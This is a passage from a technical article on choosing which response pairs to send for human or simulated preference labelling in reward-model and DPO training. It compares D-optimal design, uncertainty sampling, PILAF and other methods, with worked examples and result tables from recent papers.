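where $\pi_i$ is the share of labels spent on pair $i$, and $z_i$ lists the attribute differences between its two responses. The determinant is small if any direction in attribute space gets few labels, so the design spreads labels across directions.

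Suppose 99 out of 100 available pairs differ by one point in format only, and the remaining pair differs by one point in accuracy only. Random selection would assign about 10 of 1,000 labels to the accuracy pair. A D-optimal design would assign it 500, by asking many raters about the same pair. This makes the rare contrast measurable, but a single pair may be unrepresentative, so generating more pairs that differ in accuracy would be better.

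In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extended this method from pairs to ranked lists. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, each with five answers, their method ranked the answers as well after 150 queries as the best alternative did after 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 queries, while the alternatives needed 1,000. They simulated the rankings from a model with fixed weights, so the results don't show how people would respond to the selected questions.

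Under the formula above, larger differences are also more informative. This is reasonable when values stay within a limited range, as Mukherjee and colleagues assume, but comparing responses five points apart in accuracy would waste labels because the outcome is nearly certain.

### Why uncertain pairs can mislead

Active selection uses the labels collected so far to choose the next pair. A popular rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose predicted win rate is closest to 50%. Other rules pick the pair with the widest margin of error. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) combines the two by subtracting the size of the estimated log-odds from the margin of error, so a positive result means that the preferred response is still in doubt.

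| Pair | Estimated log-odds | Margin of error | Margin minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose B, and a rule based only on the margin of error would choose A, even though A's winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses C.

In theory, the paper's rule can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 independent attributes, one with a weight of 0.1 and the rest with a weight of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on margins of error needs about 10,000 labels to find the sign of every weight, while the paper's rule needs about 200.

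Active selection can in effect turn a wide pool into a narrow one, because the uncertain pairs it selects are often near ties, and raters may decide near ties on minor attributes. Suppose the model that selects pairs measures accuracy but not format. The pairs it predicts least confidently will have nearly equal accuracy. If it takes only pairs from the wide pool that differ by less than 0.1 points in accuracy, accuracy will account for about 5% of the explained variance in the selected data, compared with 98.5% in the pool.

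If the model includes measures of both attributes, near ties can help show how raters trade one off against the other. A pair in which one response leads by 0.25 points in accuracy and trails by one point in format should split raters evenly if they give accuracy four times the weight of format, so a departure from an even split suggests a different ratio. This works only if raters use the same weights for near ties as for other pairs.

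A synthetic test by Zhao and Jun shows that uncertainty sampling can miss attributes even when raters' weights are fixed. They created 60 pairs with clear winners, which differed in many ways, and 40 near ties, nearly all of which differed in the same way. Uncertainty sampling mostly selected the near ties for labeling, so the labels revealed little about the other differences. It did much worse than the other methods, including random selection.

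On human labels from Anthropic's data, reward models trained using Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out preferences better than those trained using any of the five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The models trained using Zhao and Jun's rule also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, when scored by two existing reward models, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

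### Choosing pairs for training

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, choose pairs to improve the model being trained and not to estimate raters' weights. Half the time, both responses come from the current model. Otherwise, the two come from altered versions of it, which pick each token using

$$(1+\beta)h_\theta - \beta h_{\text{ref}} \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\beta)h_\theta + \beta h_{\text{ref}},$$

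where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the current and reference models give to each possible next token. One version goes further in the direction training has already taken, and the other goes part of the way back. Feng and colleagues prove that with a slightly more exact version of this rule, fitting the preferences moves the model approximately in the direction that most improves its true objective.

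The PILAF experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model in place of human raters. In a second round of DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less labelling and training. The trained model also ended closer to the reference model than it did with ordinary sampling, although generating each pair took about 1.5 times as much computation.

Their analysis implies that a comparison is most informative when the responses are similar in quality but would change the model in very different ways. Such pairs could be risky with human raters, who might choose based on a large difference in style. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, so this couldn't happen in the experiments.

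Other results favour wide gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing one pair per prompt from the responses of 30 models, with a language model as the judge. The table shows gains in points out of 100.

| Pair chosen | Four benchmarks, after DPO | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
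| Two responses likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a 32-billion against a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Seeking uncertainty was worse than choosing at random for DPO and made no clear difference for reward models. Always pairing the same two models was best for DPO and worst for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

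*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in repeated rounds of DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule chose uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Active selection did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one small model. All the responses came from the model being trained, so there may have been few wide gaps to find, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models.

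These experiments measure performance per label, not whether the selected pairs accurately represent what raters value. It is sensible to label some random pairs as well and to record each pair's chance of selection, so that researchers can reweight the data. Without the random pairs, reweighting could not account for pairs that the selection rule would never choose.

### Which pool should be the target?

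No pool is neutral, so the choice of target pool should depend on the purpose. A reward model that will choose among one assistant's answers should be accurate on pairs of that assistant's answers. As the assistant improves, these pairs cover a narrower range of quality, and rare but serious errors may nearly vanish from them. A developer who wants the reward model to keep penalising such errors has to include them in the pool more often than they occur in the assistant's answers.

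*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity or conciseness, had decided 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, then kept the mix of features constant over later rounds of training. This limited the drift towards a few dominant features, and the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by about two points more than with ordinary repeated DPO. But the mix taken from the earlier dataset depends on which responses UltraFeedback happened to compare, as well as on what its judge valued.

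Weights per unit describe raters better than apparent importance does, provided that researchers state the range over which they estimated the weights. Researchers should report the pairing rule with any measure that depends on the pool. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this for their 6% figure by specifying that both options are drawn independently from the same collection.

Researchers can also report results for several plausible targets. In the example with the padded answer, developers would learn more from the share of padded answers at which the top answer changes than from either ranking alone.
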